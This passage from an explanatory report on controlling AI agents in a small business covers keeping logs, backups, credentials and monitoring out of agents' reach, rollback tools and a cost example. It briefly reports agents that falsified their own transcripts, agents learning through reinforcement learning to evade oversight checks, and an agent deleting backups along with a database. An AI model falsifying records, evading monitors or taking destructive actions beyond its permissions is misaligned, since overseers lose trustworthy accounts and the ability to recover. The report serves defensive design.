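Human overseers can't safely rely on every agent's transcripts. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, falsified parts of theirs. Those transcripts were wrong even if the agents weren't trying to deceive people. Nannini and colleagues also list evasion of oversight as a risk for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If a model earns more reward when a check fails to catch it, training may strengthen whatever behaviour caused the failure.

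An attacker who misleads an agent could have the same effect as an agent with its own aim. An honest agent can do it too, as when the PocketOS agent deleted the ordinary backups along with the database. The shop therefore doesn't need to decide what an agent "wants" before it separates the agent from the controls:

| What the agent must not be able to change | What the shop loses otherwise |
|---|---|
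| Logs | A reliable account of what happened |
| Backups and their encryption keys | The ability to restore |
| Credentials for recovery and for changing permissions | Limits that hold and a stop that lasts |
| Monitoring software and its rules | The assurance that an alarm will go off |

This separation should also cover the list of approved agents and the records of human approvals. Otherwise, the shop could have well-protected logs of refunds that nobody was entitled to approve.

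Controls that run alongside the agent can fail together with it, so Kainan and Hershman place the final check on a different system, which rejects work that arrives without valid evidence. The shop could apply this to refunds by having the payment service pay only after a separate log confirms that it has stored the request. Every refund paid through the service would then have an entry, even if the agent's own trace were empty, though the entry could still contain a false reason.

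Recovery tools also need protection from agents, because the tools have broad permission to overwrite data. Ding and colleagues discuss rollback as a new target for attacks. An unnecessary restore could erase a day of correct orders just as a deletion could.

*When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Cohesity is working on Maestro, which will let customers direct its backup platform through AI systems such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Cohesity had prototypes with Claude in November 2026 but no date for general release. An assistant could save time in an emergency by finding the right snapshot, but Maestro also brings an AI system closer to the backups that are supposed to be out of agents' reach. A cautious customer would let the assistant search for copies and propose a restore, but would require a person to start it and give the assistant no permission to delete copies or shorten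 their retention period.

Separation does not stop the complaints agent from misusing the permissions it needs to do its job, because it can do so without touching a log or a backup. Tallam states that his architecture governs what agents do, not how models behave. A well-protected system would still let the agent pay a permitted refund for a bad reason, though staff could trust the record of the payment.

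### Does undo make companies less careful?

Vendors argue that companies can give agents more freedom if they can reverse the agents' mistakes. Cassidy, a security officer at Rubrik, writes in *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience* that fast recovery combined with an investigation of the cause gives organisations the confidence to use AI at scale. In Kovar's interview, Cohesity's chief executive, Sanjay Poonen, said fast recovery was at least as important as detection and prevention.

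Rollback can reduce the number of agent actions that people need to approve. People who can't undo an action may insist on approving every harmless step, and then stop reading what they approve. An organization loses little by letting an agent rearrange a draft without approval if someone can restore the earlier version in a second.

But a company that feels safer may also take more risks. Suppose the agent settles 60 simple complaints a day and gets one wrong, at an average cost of 100 dollars. The shop buys an undo tool that recovers 70% of that cost, and then lets the agent settle all 300 complaints:

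| Arrangement | Complaints settled by the agent | Mistakes | Loss after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No undo | 60 | 1 | 100 dollars |
| Undo | 60 | 1 | 30 dollars |
| Undo and more freedom | 300 | 5 | 150 dollars |

The loss per complaint falls from about $1.67 to $0.50, but the total daily loss rises by half. In this example, the shop loses more each day than it did without undo once the agent handles over 200 complaints a day. This might still be worthwhile, since employees also make mistakes and their time costs money. However, the calculation assumes that the agent makes mistakes no more often on the harder complaints and that undo works equally well for them. If those complaints more often involve irreversible actions, such as revealing an address, the loss could be much larger.

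Giving an agent more freedom can also create more work for the people who check it. SC Media reports that in a survey by Rubrik's research unit, Rubrik Zero Labs, 81% of IT and security leaders said agents cause a net loss of efficiency because auditing and monitoring them takes more time than the agents were meant to save. Nearly nine in ten wanted to be able to reverse an agent's actions without restoring entire systems. The share expecting recovery from a cyber incident to take a day or longer rose from 18% in 2024 to 38% in 2026.

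SC Media's report doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions, and Rubrik sells what nine in ten respondents said they wanted. The 81% figure is also based on opinions about time rather than measurements. IT and security leaders are well placed to notice the hours their teams spend monitoring agents, but may know less about the hours agents save in sales or customer service. Most people would probably say yes to a more precise undo function if the question didn't mention its price or limits.

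If the 81% is roughly right, it supports rollback less than it seems to, because undo saves work after somebody has found a mistake. The burden in the survey comes from auditing and monitoring, which includes looking for mistakes. Rubrik's chief transformation officer, Kavitha Mariappan, told SC Media that companies are shifting costs to the teams responsible for maintaining operations. A rollback product could shorten those teams' repairs without reducing the number of records they have to check, and that number could grow if the company expands its use of agents.

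Software could take over some of that work by starting the repair automatically. Cohesity's link with ServiceNow, for example, can trigger recovery when an agent deletes data. This makes sense for a table that should never be deleted. But an ordinary deletion may be correct, as when an agent erases a customer's data at her request, so the software must first distinguish mistakes from legitimate deletions.

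A fair test of the vendors' argument would give undo to some teams and not others, then count completed tasks, harmful mistakes and hours of review in both groups. The figures on Claude Code don't show whether experienced users skip approvals because they expect to be able to undo mistakes, so they can't confirm or refute the argument.

Until there is better evidence, the shop can limit the agent to the amount of work its staff can check while a mistake is still reversible. Suppose the shop holds supplier orders for an hour, the agent places 40 an hour, and each takes two minutes to check. One employee can check at most 30 orders an hour, so the other ten would go to the supplier unchecked. The shop could assign a second person, let the agent place fewer orders, or hold each order until someone has checked it. A longer hold alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the queue would keep growing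 by ten orders an hour.
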